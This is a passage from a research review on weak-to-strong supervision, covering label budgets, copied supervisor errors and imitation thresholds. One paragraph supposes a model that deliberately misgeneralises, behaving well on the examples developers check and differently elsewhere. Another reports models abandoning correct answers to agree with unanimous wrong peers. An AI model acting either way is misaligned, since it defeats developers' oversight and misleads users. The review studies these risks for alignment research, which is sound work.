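Mallen and Belrose then tried students of different sizes on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects. An older OpenAI model, davinci-002, supplied weak labels that were 70.2% correct. Neither 256 nor 1,024 trusted labels reliably brought out what Llama 3 8B knew, but the same numbers brought out most of what Llama 3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten trusted examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so the researchers never found a budget small enough for weak labels to be worth buying.

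If that pattern holds, all three regimes occur at smaller budgets when the student is stronger. For a company with a current model, ten verdicts from the specialist might be more useful than hundreds from the engineer. But GPT-4o-mini differed from the Llama models in more than size. OpenAI had already trained it as an assistant, possibly on similar exam questions, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service may include its own improvements. The Llama students also had to learn a new output layer from scratch, while GPT-4o-mini answered with its existing words for "yes" and "no".

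### Objections, and what later studies answer

The experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and every task was a yes-or-no question of a kind common in pretraining data. The errors in the weak labels came from a small model rather than a person. The best accuracy was 88%, so the results offer little guidance on reaching 99%, which someone checking software for security holes would want. Mallen and Belrose could not study accuracies that high because their benchmarks contain too many wrong answers. They suggest that trusted labels could matter more there, to settle unusual cases, or less, if the model already represents the task clearly.

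In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) spent the whole budget on trusted labels and used those to produce the weak ones. They trained a linear probe on 500 pairs of answers that people had compared, used the probe to mark the better answer in up to 50,000 more pairs, and trained a model on the resulting labels. On a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, the probe was right only 57% to 62% of the time, but people agreed with each other on just 63% of those pairs.

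An AI judge then compared these models with models trained directly on the same 500 human labels. For four of the five models, which came from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, it preferred the version trained on the probe's labels. For Qwen 3 14B, it preferred that version in 47% of cases and the directly trained one in 29%, and the rest were ties. When the direct training used 1,000 human labels, the judge still preferred the version trained on the probe's labels for four of the five models, but with 2,500 it preferred direct training for all five. Trusted labels alone therefore become better at about the same point as Mallen and Belrose found, despite a very different task. That point probably depends on the training method, since Galatolo and Beloucif used the one most sensitive to wrong labels.

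For strategy games, *Trust Functions* (2026) compared correct labels with an equal number of weak labels that had passed a filter trained to predict when the supervisor can be trusted. The filtered labels gave better results in 8 of 12 combinations of student and budget, including both students at 1,000 and at 5,000 examples. With 500 examples, the students scored near zero with either kind of label, so 50 may also be too few. The filter also needs training examples, so its labels take more data to produce than ordinary weak ones.

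Several studies have compared human labels with cheap labels from language models. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), models trained on 1,497 human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than models trained on the same number of machine labels. Using all 11,451 machine labels still left a gap of 1.1 to 2.3 points. The machine labels cost less than 70 cents in total, including the trials to pick a labelling model, so they would be better value per point at almost any price for human labels.

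*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which identifies the accounting rules that apply to a company's reports, found no clear difference between training on 1,616 pairs checked by people and training on 4,930 pairs on which three language models agreed. The human labels did somewhat better on rules that appeared in training and the machine labels on rules that did not, but the margins of error overlapped, and only 25 rules were new. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), which links known software flaws to the methods attackers use, trained its classifier only on expert-curated labels and kept automatically derived labels separate as a weak signal.

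More expensive labels aren't always better. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) added machine labels to crowd workers' ratings and got better results than with the human ratings alone in 12 of 18 tests, probably because many of the crowd's ratings were wrong.

These results don't settle the objection about human mistakes, since the cheap labeller was nearly always a language model. None of these studies tested a model that deliberately misgeneralises, behaving as its developers want on the examples they check and differently elsewhere. Such a model could fit every trusted label and every correct weak one. More trusted labels would expose it only if they included examples where its behaviour differs from what the developers want, and those could be hard for the developers to find.

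### Replacing a crowd with a few hundred expert labels

Companies have tested this trade-off with people supplying both the good and the poor labels. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), a short account of work at Google Research, reports one of the largest reductions in the number of labels. Models trained on 250 to 450 expert labels did as well as or better than models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. A language model first labelled a large pool of examples. The developers then found clusters where its positive and negative labels overlapped, sent those examples to experts, fine-tuned the model on their labels and repeated the process for five or six rounds.

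Going from 100,000 labels to a few hundred is a reduction of 220 to 400 times, and the 10,000 in the title is an upper limit. The expert labels were more accurate, but the developers had also picked the most confusing examples for the experts to label. Without a test in which crowd workers label the same few hundred examples, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the experts.

*Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025), a marketing study, arrived at a similar number without choosing difficult examples. It trained a language model to extract customer needs, using examples that professional analysts had written. The model's performance rose steadily between 75 and 600 examples and then levelled off, so beyond that point the analysts' time would have been better used on something else. The model did about as well when the 600 examples came from four product categories as when they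 came from all ten.

In the most recent industrial case, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models released that year by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on six tasks from the investment firm Bridgewater, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor. The models averaged about 50% accuracy with a plain description of the task. Instructions written by the experts raised that to between 74% and 78%, below the 80% the investors wanted. An open model fine-tuned on the experts' labels did better than all of these models.

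Much of the gain came from better instructions, before any fine-tuning. For article relevance, the experts suggested replacing two labels with three: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. A specialist's hour may therefore be better spent describing the task in writing than labeling more examples. The investors could then use labels to convey what they found hard to put into words.

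But Bridgewater wanted the model to copy its experts. An article is "interesting" if an experienced investor thinks so, so imitating the supervisor is nearly the same as learning the intended concept. By contrast, whether a code change contains a security hole does not depend on what the engineer thinks of it. The financial result shows that a small amount of expert judgement can be worth paying for, but it does not show that a student can overcome the experts' mistakes.

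### Theory on mixing and replacing labels

Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020), in *Strength from Weakness*, give a mathematical reason for training on weak labels first. Their method uses m weak labels and n trusted ones:

1. Train a model on the m weak labels, so that it learns which features of the input are useful.
2. Run that model on the n trusted examples and add its output to each one as an extra input.
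3. Train the final predictor on the n trusted labels.

With n trusted labels alone, the usual guarantee is that the excess error (the error beyond that of the best available predictor) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With enough weak labels as well, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 50 trusted labels to 200 would halve the first bound but cut the second to a quarter. The weak labels make each trusted label more useful because the final stage of training no longer has to learn the useful features.

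The faster rate can require many weak labels. If the weak labels are categories such as "safe" and "dangerous", and the error on them shrinks as 1/√m, then m has to grow in proportion to n². With fifty trusted labels, that would mean about 2,500 weak ones, although the theorem leaves out constants and so doesn't give an exact number. If the weak labels are continuous values, m has to grow as n⁴. A pretrained model has already learned many useful features, which may be why far fewer weak labels were enough for Mallen and Belrose.

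The theorem also requires that features that predict the weak labels help to predict the trusted ones. The engineer's labels would partly satisfy this, because they reflect real security problems. But they also reflect the length and confidence of the comments, so in the last stage the student would have to use the trusted labels to learn to ignore the comments.

Buying weak labels instead of trusted ones has a more limited effect. In *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) proved that, for linear students, weak labels can beat the same number of correct labels, even at the same price. This happens when the student has more features than examples. It has too little data to estimate the effects of minor features, so their influence on the correct labels acts like noise. A supervisor that ignores those features produces labels that are easier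 to learn from. The fewer the examples, the more features the ideal supervisor ignores. Once examples outnumber features, weak labels can't beat correct ones.

The weak labels do not change how fast the error falls as the data grows, however. Both errors follow

error ≈ c / n^k

with a smaller c for the best possible weak labels but the same k. In the paper's main illustration k is 0.5, so halving the error takes four times as many labels of either kind. This fits with the faster rate that Robinson and colleagues proved, because they added weak labels to trusted ones, whereas Ildiz and colleagues replaced one with the other.

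The advantage depends on a supervisor that is right about everything it considers and overlooks only minor details. Ildiz and colleagues trained a large image classifier on photographs labeled by three small ones. It beat its supervisors every time but never beat the same classifier trained on correct labels, apparently because real supervisors don't omit the features that should be omitted. An engineer who trusts long comments is even further from the ideal, because they rely on a misleading feature and also miss useful ones.

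Mixing sources does not remove a bias that all of them have. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, for a class of regression problems, that a student trained on biased weak labels does not converge on the truth however many labels it gets, and that combining those labels with a second biased source generally doesn't fix this.

### Spending a little first to find the right split

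None of these theorems gives the engineer a ratio to use. There is an exact one for a simpler problem, estimating a quantity such as the share of dangerous changes, in *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026). The method gets a model's predictions on many examples and corrects them with trusted labels on a few. The most precise estimate for the money comes from

trusted examples / cheap examples = (spread of the model's errors / spread of its predictions) × √(cheap price / trusted price)

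If a cheap example costs a tenth as much as a trusted one and the errors vary half as much as the predictions, the ratio of trusted to cheap examples is 0.16, or about six cheap examples for each trusted one. The ratio depends on the square root of the relative cost, so making the cheap examples 100 times cheaper increases the number of them per trusted example only tenfold. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) also minimises the variance of the estimate when choosing between full labels and cheaper judgements of which of two outputs is better.

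The formula is for estimation and doesn't apply directly to training a student, but training presents the same practical difficulty. The best split depends on how wrong the cheap labels are, which nobody knows at the start. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* therefore proposes spending a small part of the budget on a pilot to measure the errors, then dividing the rest accordingly. The engineer could ask the specialists to check ten of the 50 changes. If they find several mistakes with something in common, the rest of the money should go on trusted labels for changes of that kind. If they find none, that is only mildly reassuring, since an engineer who mislabels a fifth of all changes would still have an 11% chance of getting ten in a row right.

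## When a model copies its supervisor's mistakes

Suppose the specialists check all 50 of the engineer's labels and find eight mistakes, most of them approvals of changes with long, confident comments. If nobody corrects those labels, the student might learn to approve changes with such comments, or it might ignore the mistakes and judge safety correctly. Experiments have produced both outcomes, and which one occurs depends heavily on how easily the student can predict the mistakes.

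### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Burns and colleagues found that reward models could overfit to weak labels after seeing each one only once, whereas overfitting usually means that a model has memorised training examples it has seen many times. When the student was much more capable than the supervisor, its accuracy against the correct answers often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of a single pass through the labels. The later labels were making the student worse on new examples, most likely by teaching it the supervisor's pattern of mistakes. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically kept rising.

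To estimate how much performance was lost, the team compared each finished student with its best version at any point in training. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 0.05 on reward modelling and 0.15 on the language tasks. This gain isn't achievable in practice, because finding the best point requires correct answers, which the supervisor doesn't have. The comparison may also slightly overstate the benefit of early stopping, since the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck.

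The engineer could hold back some weak labels and stop training when the student matches them best. On the language tasks, this method captured only about a third of the possible gain. A student matches the held-back labels better once it begins to copy the engineer's mistakes, so the test can't detect the copying.

### Counting shared mistakes

PGR does not separate copied mistakes from new ones, so Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test cases on which student and supervisor give the same answer. When there are only two possible labels, the overlap follows from three numbers:

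share of cases both get wrong = (agreement + 1 − supervisor's accuracy − student's accuracy) / 2

In the earlier example, the supervisor is 60% accurate and the student is 75% accurate. If they agree on 85% of cases, both are wrong on 25%, so the supervisor also made all of the student's mistakes. If they agree on 55%, both are wrong on 10%, which is the overlap we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated.

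In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, agreement between student and supervisor was high for every task and model size, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy on a two-label task, more than half of the student's mistakes are also the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues conclude that the students were imitating some of the errors. Some of the mistakes would probably overlap even without imitation, because some questions are hard for every model and some answer keys are wrong. A useful baseline would be the overlap between the supervisor's mistakes and those of a strong model trained on correct labels.

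### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

In the experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, and the difference was especially large when the supervisor was wrong. The opposite might be expected, because a larger model has more capacity to fit its supervisor's habits.

Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. They cite earlier research on distillation (training one model to reproduce another's outputs), which found that models are surprisingly bad at matching each other's predictions even when they have the capacity to.

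A simpler explanation is that larger students may disagree with the supervisor's mistakes more often just because they know more of the answers. If the supervisor gets a yes-or-no question wrong, a student that disagrees is right. The difference between the explanations matters to the engineer because a student that has trouble predicting small models might have no trouble predicting a person, whereas a student that knows a lot about security has some protection whoever supplies the labels.

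In chess, a student that disagrees with its supervisor may still choose a bad move instead of using what it already knows. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less in chess too, but their PGR was lower. Some strong students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without fine-tuning.

Later work finds the same trend, but not always of the same size. In *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), ordinary weak-to-strong training produced agreement between student and supervisor of 0.90 for the smallest students and 0.87 for the largest, so even the largest usually followed the supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined how similar the supervisor and student were before training, using 12 pairs of open models and 15 language tasks. According to Li and Cai, that work shows the gains depend on how well the two models'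 abilities complement each other, not just on accuracy. This fits the simpler explanation that a student corrects its supervisor on questions where it knows something the supervisor doesn't.

### The same error rate with different mistakes

Burns and colleagues also held the accuracy of the labels fixed and changed only which labels were wrong. In one experiment, they trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a model from the GPT-4 family computes for science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student ended up little better than the supervisor, and the two agreed far more often than the supervisor was right.

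The team then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they took labels from a supervisor that used 300 features and flipped some of those at random. The student recovered roughly the accuracy of the 300-feature supervisor, so it had filtered out the random flips but kept the systematic mistakes.

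They ran a similar test on several of the language tasks. Each set of labels had the same error rate as a real weak supervisor, but the wrong labels fell on different examples:

- examples chosen at random
- the longest prompts, or the shortest
- the examples on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident
- the examples that this strong model got right with the most confidence

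PGR varied greatly between the label sets. With labels flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training. With labels from a real weak model, they often improved for a while and then began to learn its errors. When the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, students learned the errors much faster.

In the most extreme test, the team made imitation trivial by writing the weak label into the prompt. Each question ended with a sentence such as "I think this is correct", followed by a request for the student's own opinion. The average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. The labels were no less accurate than before, but the student could predict them perfectly by reading the prompt. The result shows that the student's own knowledge has little effect once the supervisor is easy to predict. It does not show that a student would imitate its supervisor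 if it had to work out the supervisor's opinion for itself.

The pattern of a supervisor's mistakes matters as much as the error rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If the mistakes are random, the true rule matches 800 labels and no general rule does much better. If the mistakes are on the 200 longest prompts, a student can match all 1,000 labels by following the true rule and reversing its answer whenever the prompt is long. Training rewards the student for learning that exception, and the student learns it quickly because length is easy to detect. The engineer's trust in long comments creates the same problem, because comment length predicts the mistakes and is easy for a model to detect.

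Most of the wrong rewards that Rahman and colleagues used in mathematics followed no such rule, which helps to explain why some of their models tolerated so many. Something similar seems to hold for written reasoning. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes earlier work by Havrilla and Iyer, in which language models tolerated many isolated mistakes, such as a single miscalculation, but were highly sensitive to even a few logical errors that corrupted every later step.

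However, random mistakes are not always the least harmful kind. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had Llama models label a set of examples themselves, then made a second set with the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. Prompts with the model's own labels always gave substantially better results. The researchers suspect that those labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. If so, the model would have made most of those mistakes anyway, so copying them did little harm. The random flips contradicted answers the model would have gotten right, and a prompt may have held too few examples for the flips to average out.

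A supervisor's most harmful mistakes are therefore likely to be those that are easy to predict and that the student would not otherwise make.

### Wrong labels in the prompt

Early research on prompts suggested that wrong labels hardly matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets. They put 16 labelled examples in each prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance typically fell by no more than 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. In some cases, prompts with only wrong labels kept more than 90% of the improvement that correctly labelled examples gave over no examples.

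The examples evidently helped in other ways. Replacing their texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points, and replacing their labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points in models that predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show a model what the inputs look like, which labels are available and how to format the answer. The model then uses what it learned in pretraining to do the task.

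One notable exception was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which lost nearly 10 points on classification when all the labels were wrong.

A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reported a much stronger effect in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They swapped the labels in the prompt, so that "positive" marked negative reviews and "negative" marked positive ones, but scored the answers against the correct labels. With 16 examples per label, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. A score that far below 50% means the model was applying the reversed rule. Small models' accuracy barely changed and often stayed above chance.

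In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied how the effect grows with the number of examples. They gave GPT-J up to 40 examples from 14 datasets. In the prompts with wrong labels, they swapped the categories consistently, so that every text about sport, for instance, carried the same wrong label. The gap in accuracy between prompts with correct and wrong labels tended to widen as they added examples, and reached 28 points at 40. GPT-J was copying the wrong labels, not just getting confused. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the particular wrong label that the examples pointed to about twice as often after 40 examples as at the start.

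Halawi and colleagues also read off the model's provisional answer at each layer, or stage of computation, in the network. Through roughly the first 13 layers of GPT-J, accuracy was about the same with correct and wrong examples. After that, it kept rising with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. Disabling everything after layer 16 raised accuracy with wrong examples from 37.4% to 47.7%, while accuracy with correct examples fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

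Part of the copying in GPT-J came from attention heads, components that draw information from earlier parts of the text. Some heads in the later layers copied the labels of similar examples. Disabling five of these heads, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples on average. This suggests that GPT-J had computed a better answer before copying overrode it. The effect was much weaker in two other models, where disabling the late layers raised accuracy with wrong examples by only 1 to 3 points.

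### Why some models ignored wrong labels and others followed them

Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as a wrong label. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so a model that ignores them can rely only on its own knowledge. A model can learn a rule from consistently swapped labels, but the rule is wrong. In the GPT-J experiment, random labels reduced performance by 15 points at 40 examples, and swapped labels reduced it by 28. These figures are not directly comparable, because more of the swapped labels were wrong. When the team swapped only half of the labels, performance fell by 12 points.

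The number of examples also matters, but only for models that follow the labels. Min and colleagues found that the effect of random labels changed little with the number of examples, but their models were largely insensitive to the labels, except for GPT-J on classification. In that same case, Halawi and colleagues saw the harm from wrong labels grow with more examples.

Model size explains another part. Google's PaLM models differ only in size, and the larger ones followed reversed labels while the smallest did not. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same trend in later models with 16 examples, both with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). Larger models presumably have firmer knowledge of what "positive" means, but they are also better at noticing and applying patterns in the examples they are given.

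This looks like the reverse of the fine-tuning result, in which larger students copied fewer mistakes, but the two results involve different kinds of wrong labels. Reversing the labels is about the simplest systematic error there is, and every example in the prompt contains it. A small language model's mistakes follow no obvious rule and are mixed in with many correct labels. A larger model may be better both at learning the simple error and at ignoring the complicated ones.

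Two models of the same size can differ a great deal in how readily they copy a supervisor's mistakes from a prompt. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, but reversed labels only lowered its accuracy to chance, and Jerry Wei and colleagues classed it as a "small" model because it behaved like one. Training also mattered, since PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% with reversed labels, while instruction-tuned versions of PaLM never fell below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) then restored the ability to follow reversed labels by fine-tuning models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels, even though that training included no reversed labels.

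### Longer prompts and newer results

Early prompts had room for only a few dozen examples, so it was unclear whether a model would eventually give up its prior preference. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested this by filling the prompts of 40- to 70-billion-parameter models with examples. The models partly learned reversed labels, but their predictions levelled off well before fully matching those labels. They learned arbitrary labels more easily than reversed ones.

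With more examples, at least some models do switch. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model came to reverse its sentiment labels for financial news, though it needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a persona. But *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models can't change what a label means from examples alone, and notes that earlier small models had trouble even with hundreds of examples.

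When Bornschein and colleagues reversed the answers in their navigation task, prompting alone taught models the reversed answers poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and combining it with examples in the prompt worked best. This helps a developer who wants the reversed rule, but if the labels are mistaken, the method that makes the best use of 50 correct labels may also be the quickest to teach the model a consistent mistake.

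A related experiment shows that a wrong opinion in the prompt can strongly affect recent models. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models answered a question, saw answers from several "peers" and could then revise their own. When the peers were unanimous, wrong answers multiplied the odds that a model would abandon a correct answer by 28.5, while correct answers multiplied the odds that it would fix a wrong one by only 5.2. Describing the peers as authorities had a smaller effect than having them agree.

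This resembles the test in which Burns and colleagues wrote the weak label into each question, but here nobody had trained the models to repeat what they read. An engineer who asks a model to review a change should therefore leave their own verdict out of the prompt. The models were slightly less confident after deferring to a unanimous group than after deferring to a divided one, so a drop in confidence might help reveal when a model has deferred.

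### Are people easier to imitate than small models?

The main reason to doubt the encouraging fine-tuning results is that the supervisors were small language models. People may be much easier to imitate, as Burns and colleagues warn. If a future model can predict the engineer's verdict as easily as the students could read the label in the prompt, PGR could also fall close to zero.

There is growing evidence that models can learn to predict people well. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reviews several language models fine-tuned on records of human behaviour, including Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on data from psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than models psychologists had designed for those tasks, and it also worked on unfamiliar tasks. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo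 and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Chiron, which predicted individual behaviour up to 28.4% more accurately than frontier language models.

Chiron's lead also shows that general-purpose models could still be better at this. In some respects, they have become less like people as they have improved. Oh and Linzen (2025) report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that as language models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at explaining how people read. They attribute this to the models having better memories than people and having read far more, which lets them anticipate words that would surprise a person.

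Language models' mistakes resemble people's in some ways but not others. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that language models make broadly the same categories of error as people. *CogBattery* (2026) compared models with published human data on 13 psychological tasks and found that a model can show the same overall bias as people while making different errors. Larger models were not consistently closer to humans. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) found that simulated participants often got the direction of an effect right but its size wrong.

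To imitate a supervisor, a model only has to be able to predict human mistakes when training rewards it for doing so, even if it doesn't make them by default. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models prompted to play a pupil with a particular misconception dropped it after almost any correction, even one aimed at a different misconception. By contrast, in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), Ross and Andreas trained models on synthetic examples of faulty reasoning, and the models got better at predicting the wrong answers that a given misconception produces.

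Fine-tuning on the engineer's labels is closer to that kind of training than to role play, so the doubt remains. It is unclear how much data the model needs to imitate the engineer. Centaur and Chiron learned from large collections of human behaviour, and 50 labels provide little information about one engineer. They might still be enough if the model has already learned how engineers generally misjudge code and the labels only have to trigger the use of that knowledge.

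### Mistakes made by real people

Experiments with human labels offer a partial check. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, had three crowd workers label each of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, deer and trucks. They also simulated labels that mistook one category for another, such as trucks for cars, as often as the workers did, but put the mistakes on randomly chosen photographs within each category. The table shows an image classifier's accuracy after training on each kind of label. With correct labels, it reached 92.9%.

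| Labels | Share wrong | Accuracy with human mistakes | Accuracy with simulated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker per photograph | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

Human labels with 9% mistakes were hardly better for training than simulated labels with 40% mistakes. The workers tended to mislabel confusing photographs, and the classifier memorised those mistakes more easily than random ones. In every row of the table, more of the lost accuracy comes from which photographs were mislabelled than from the error rate and the confused categories combined.

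The gap was only 1.2 points on a harder dataset with 100 categories, so the effect is not always this large. The classifier also lacked a language model's broad knowledge. Still, the results are direct evidence that experiments with random errors can make human labels look safer than they are.

Some human mistakes are hard to learn from answers alone. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated worked solutions based on 20 algebra mistakes that earlier research had identified in pupils, such as expanding a(x + b) as ax + b. They fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on these solutions. When the training data included only the final wrong answers, the models never acquired the misconceptions reliably, however many examples were used. They did when the data included the full working, although 5 to 80 examples of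 each misconception were too few when a model had to learn ten at once.

A model trained on a single misconception also applied it to problems where a pupil with that misconception would have answered correctly. Making correct solutions 25% of the training data was enough to prevent this.

This result is only mildly reassuring for the engineer. If the engineer labels code "safe" without explaining why, the student might not pick up a subtle misunderstanding of how a database handles input. But the student can still learn the engineer's habit of trusting long comments, because the comments are visible in the code. The result is also another reason to be careful with written explanations, since an explanation that contains a mistake in reasoning shows the student exactly how to reproduce it.

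When many people supply the labels, their individual mistakes can cancel out. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small chess models to predict the next move in games by human players below a chosen rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500, but only at a low temperature. This setting makes a model nearly always choose the move it assigns the highest probability, which acts like a majority vote. If a third of the players blunder in a given position, but each in a different way, the most common move is still a good one.

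A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that the vote helps only when the players are varied enough. In their theory, a model can also surpass a single expert if the expert's mistakes are random. A single engineer who keeps making the same mistakes meets neither condition. Even with several engineers, *REALM* (2026) points out, ordinary fine-tuning treats every label as equally trustworthy, so the model learns the errors of the less expert labellers.

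Wen and colleagues ran the human experiment closest in size to the engineer's case. They asked five people to judge which of two blog posts a man had written, a task on which language models far outperform people. The five labelled 48 pairs for use in a prompt and got 53.8% right. On a separate set of 100 pairs, they scored about 60%. The model reached 80% with correct labels but scored lower with the human ones.

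That result shows that a few dozen poor labels can fail to bring out an ability the model clearly has. It does not show that the model copied the labellers, because labels that are right 53.8% of the time on a two-way choice carry almost no information. A direct test would need a model that knows the subject well, labellers who are mostly right but make consistent mistakes, and a count of how often the model repeats those mistakes on new cases. Burns and colleagues proposed a similar test in 2023, with primary-school children supervising the strongest available models.

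## How the number of labels changes what is copied

Researchers can use simplified models to calculate how many labels it takes before random errors average out and systematic errors dominate.

### What random error costs

Suppose the student has to estimate how strongly one feature of a code change, such as a call to an outdated library, goes with danger. Count each "dangerous" label as +1 and each "safe" label as −1. If random slips flip a share e of the labels, the remaining 1 − e still point the right way, so

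measured association = (1 − e) × true association − e × true association = (1 − 2e) × true association

Chance variation in the estimate is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, and flipped labels hardly change that variation when the association is weak. If a fraction e of the labels are flipped, the student needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect the diluted association as reliably as it would without flips.

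| Random error rate | Labels needed, compared with correct ones | What 50 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times | 40 correct labels |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 32 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 18 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 8 |
| 40% | 25 times | 2 |

If the engineer's eight mistakes were all random slips, the 50 labels would be as useful as about 23 correct ones. Random mistakes do more harm when one correct label would be enough to decide between two rules, as it is on an example where the rules give different answers. If 20% of labels are randomly wrong, it takes a majority vote of seven such labels to pick the right rule 97% of the time.

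### Why more labels do not remove systematic error

If the engineer approves 90% of the dangerous changes that have long comments, a single label on such a change has a 10% chance of being right. The majority of 11 labels has only a 0.03% chance, so the extra labels just make the wrong answer look more certain.

Weak models make errors of this second kind. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out that a weak model's label is a fixed function of the input. If the model mislabels an input, it gives the same wrong label every time, so the standard theory of noisy labels, which assumes random errors, doesn't apply. The factor in the table is a fair guide only when the student can't find the pattern in the mistakes.

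Yao and colleagues prove a bound with separate terms for the two kinds of error. Their student learns one direction in a high-dimensional space, and pretraining has already placed it near the right one. As labels are added, the bound moves from the student's starting error towards a floor. Smaller training steps reduce one part of the floor. The other part grows with the square of the supervisor's systematic bias, and neither more labels nor smaller steps change it. In their simulations, well-pretrained students quickly became more accurate than the supervisor and levelled off, then drifted slowly back towards the supervisor's accuracy with further training.

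Weak labels also can't show whether the student has improved. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the supervisors give the same labels but the correct answers differ. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 1 higher than that supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. Without trusted labels, any method of judging whether training helped will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, even with unlimited data. The number of trusted labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on the number of unsettled differences between the resulting students, which is always smaller than the number of supervisors.

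### A simple model of when imitation wins

EleutherAI's Bayesian explanation implies that there is a number of labels at which the supervisor's habits outweigh the student's prior preference for the truth. The following model is only an illustration of how to calculate it. It compares two rules:

- Exact imitation predicts every one of the supervisor's labels, mistakes included.
- The intended concept plus noise predicts the correct answer and treats a share e of the labels as unexplained slips.

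Imitation gave every label a probability of 1. The other rule gave each correct label a probability of 1 − e and each wrong one a probability of e. A correct label therefore multiplies the odds in favour of imitation by 1/(1 − e), and a wrong one multiplies them by 1/e. At a 10% error rate, those factors are 1.11 and 10. The average shift per label, in natural logarithms, is the entropy of the errors:

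H(e) = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

On average, imitation overtakes the intended concept when

n = ln(prior odds for the intended concept) / H(e)

| Error rate | Odds of 1,000 to 1 | 1 million to 1 | 1 billion to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71 labels | 141 | 212 |
| 5% | 35 | 70 | 105 |
| 10% | 22 | 43 | 64 |
| 20% | 14 | 28 | 42 |

At a 10% error rate, making the prior preference against imitation a thousand times stronger delays imitation by only about 21 labels. Reducing the error rate to 2% delays it longer, but each remaining mistake then has a larger effect, multiplying the odds of imitation by 50. Imitation becomes favored after about three mistakes at a 2% error rate and about four at 10%.

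These are averages, and individual sets differ. In a set of 43 labels with a 10% error rate, imitation comes out ahead only if there are at least five mistakes, which happens in about 43% of such sets. The engineer's set, with eight mistakes in 50 labels, would favour imitation by a factor of about 3.5 billion if imitation predicted all eight.

That condition is the model's strongest assumption. If the student mispredicts a share f of the engineer's labels, the average evidence per label falls to H(e) − H(f). With a 10% error rate and f at 5%, a student with prior odds of a million to one needs 110 labels to switch to imitation, up from 43. If the engineer's mistakes are random, the student can't predict them, so f is at least as high as e and the student never switches.

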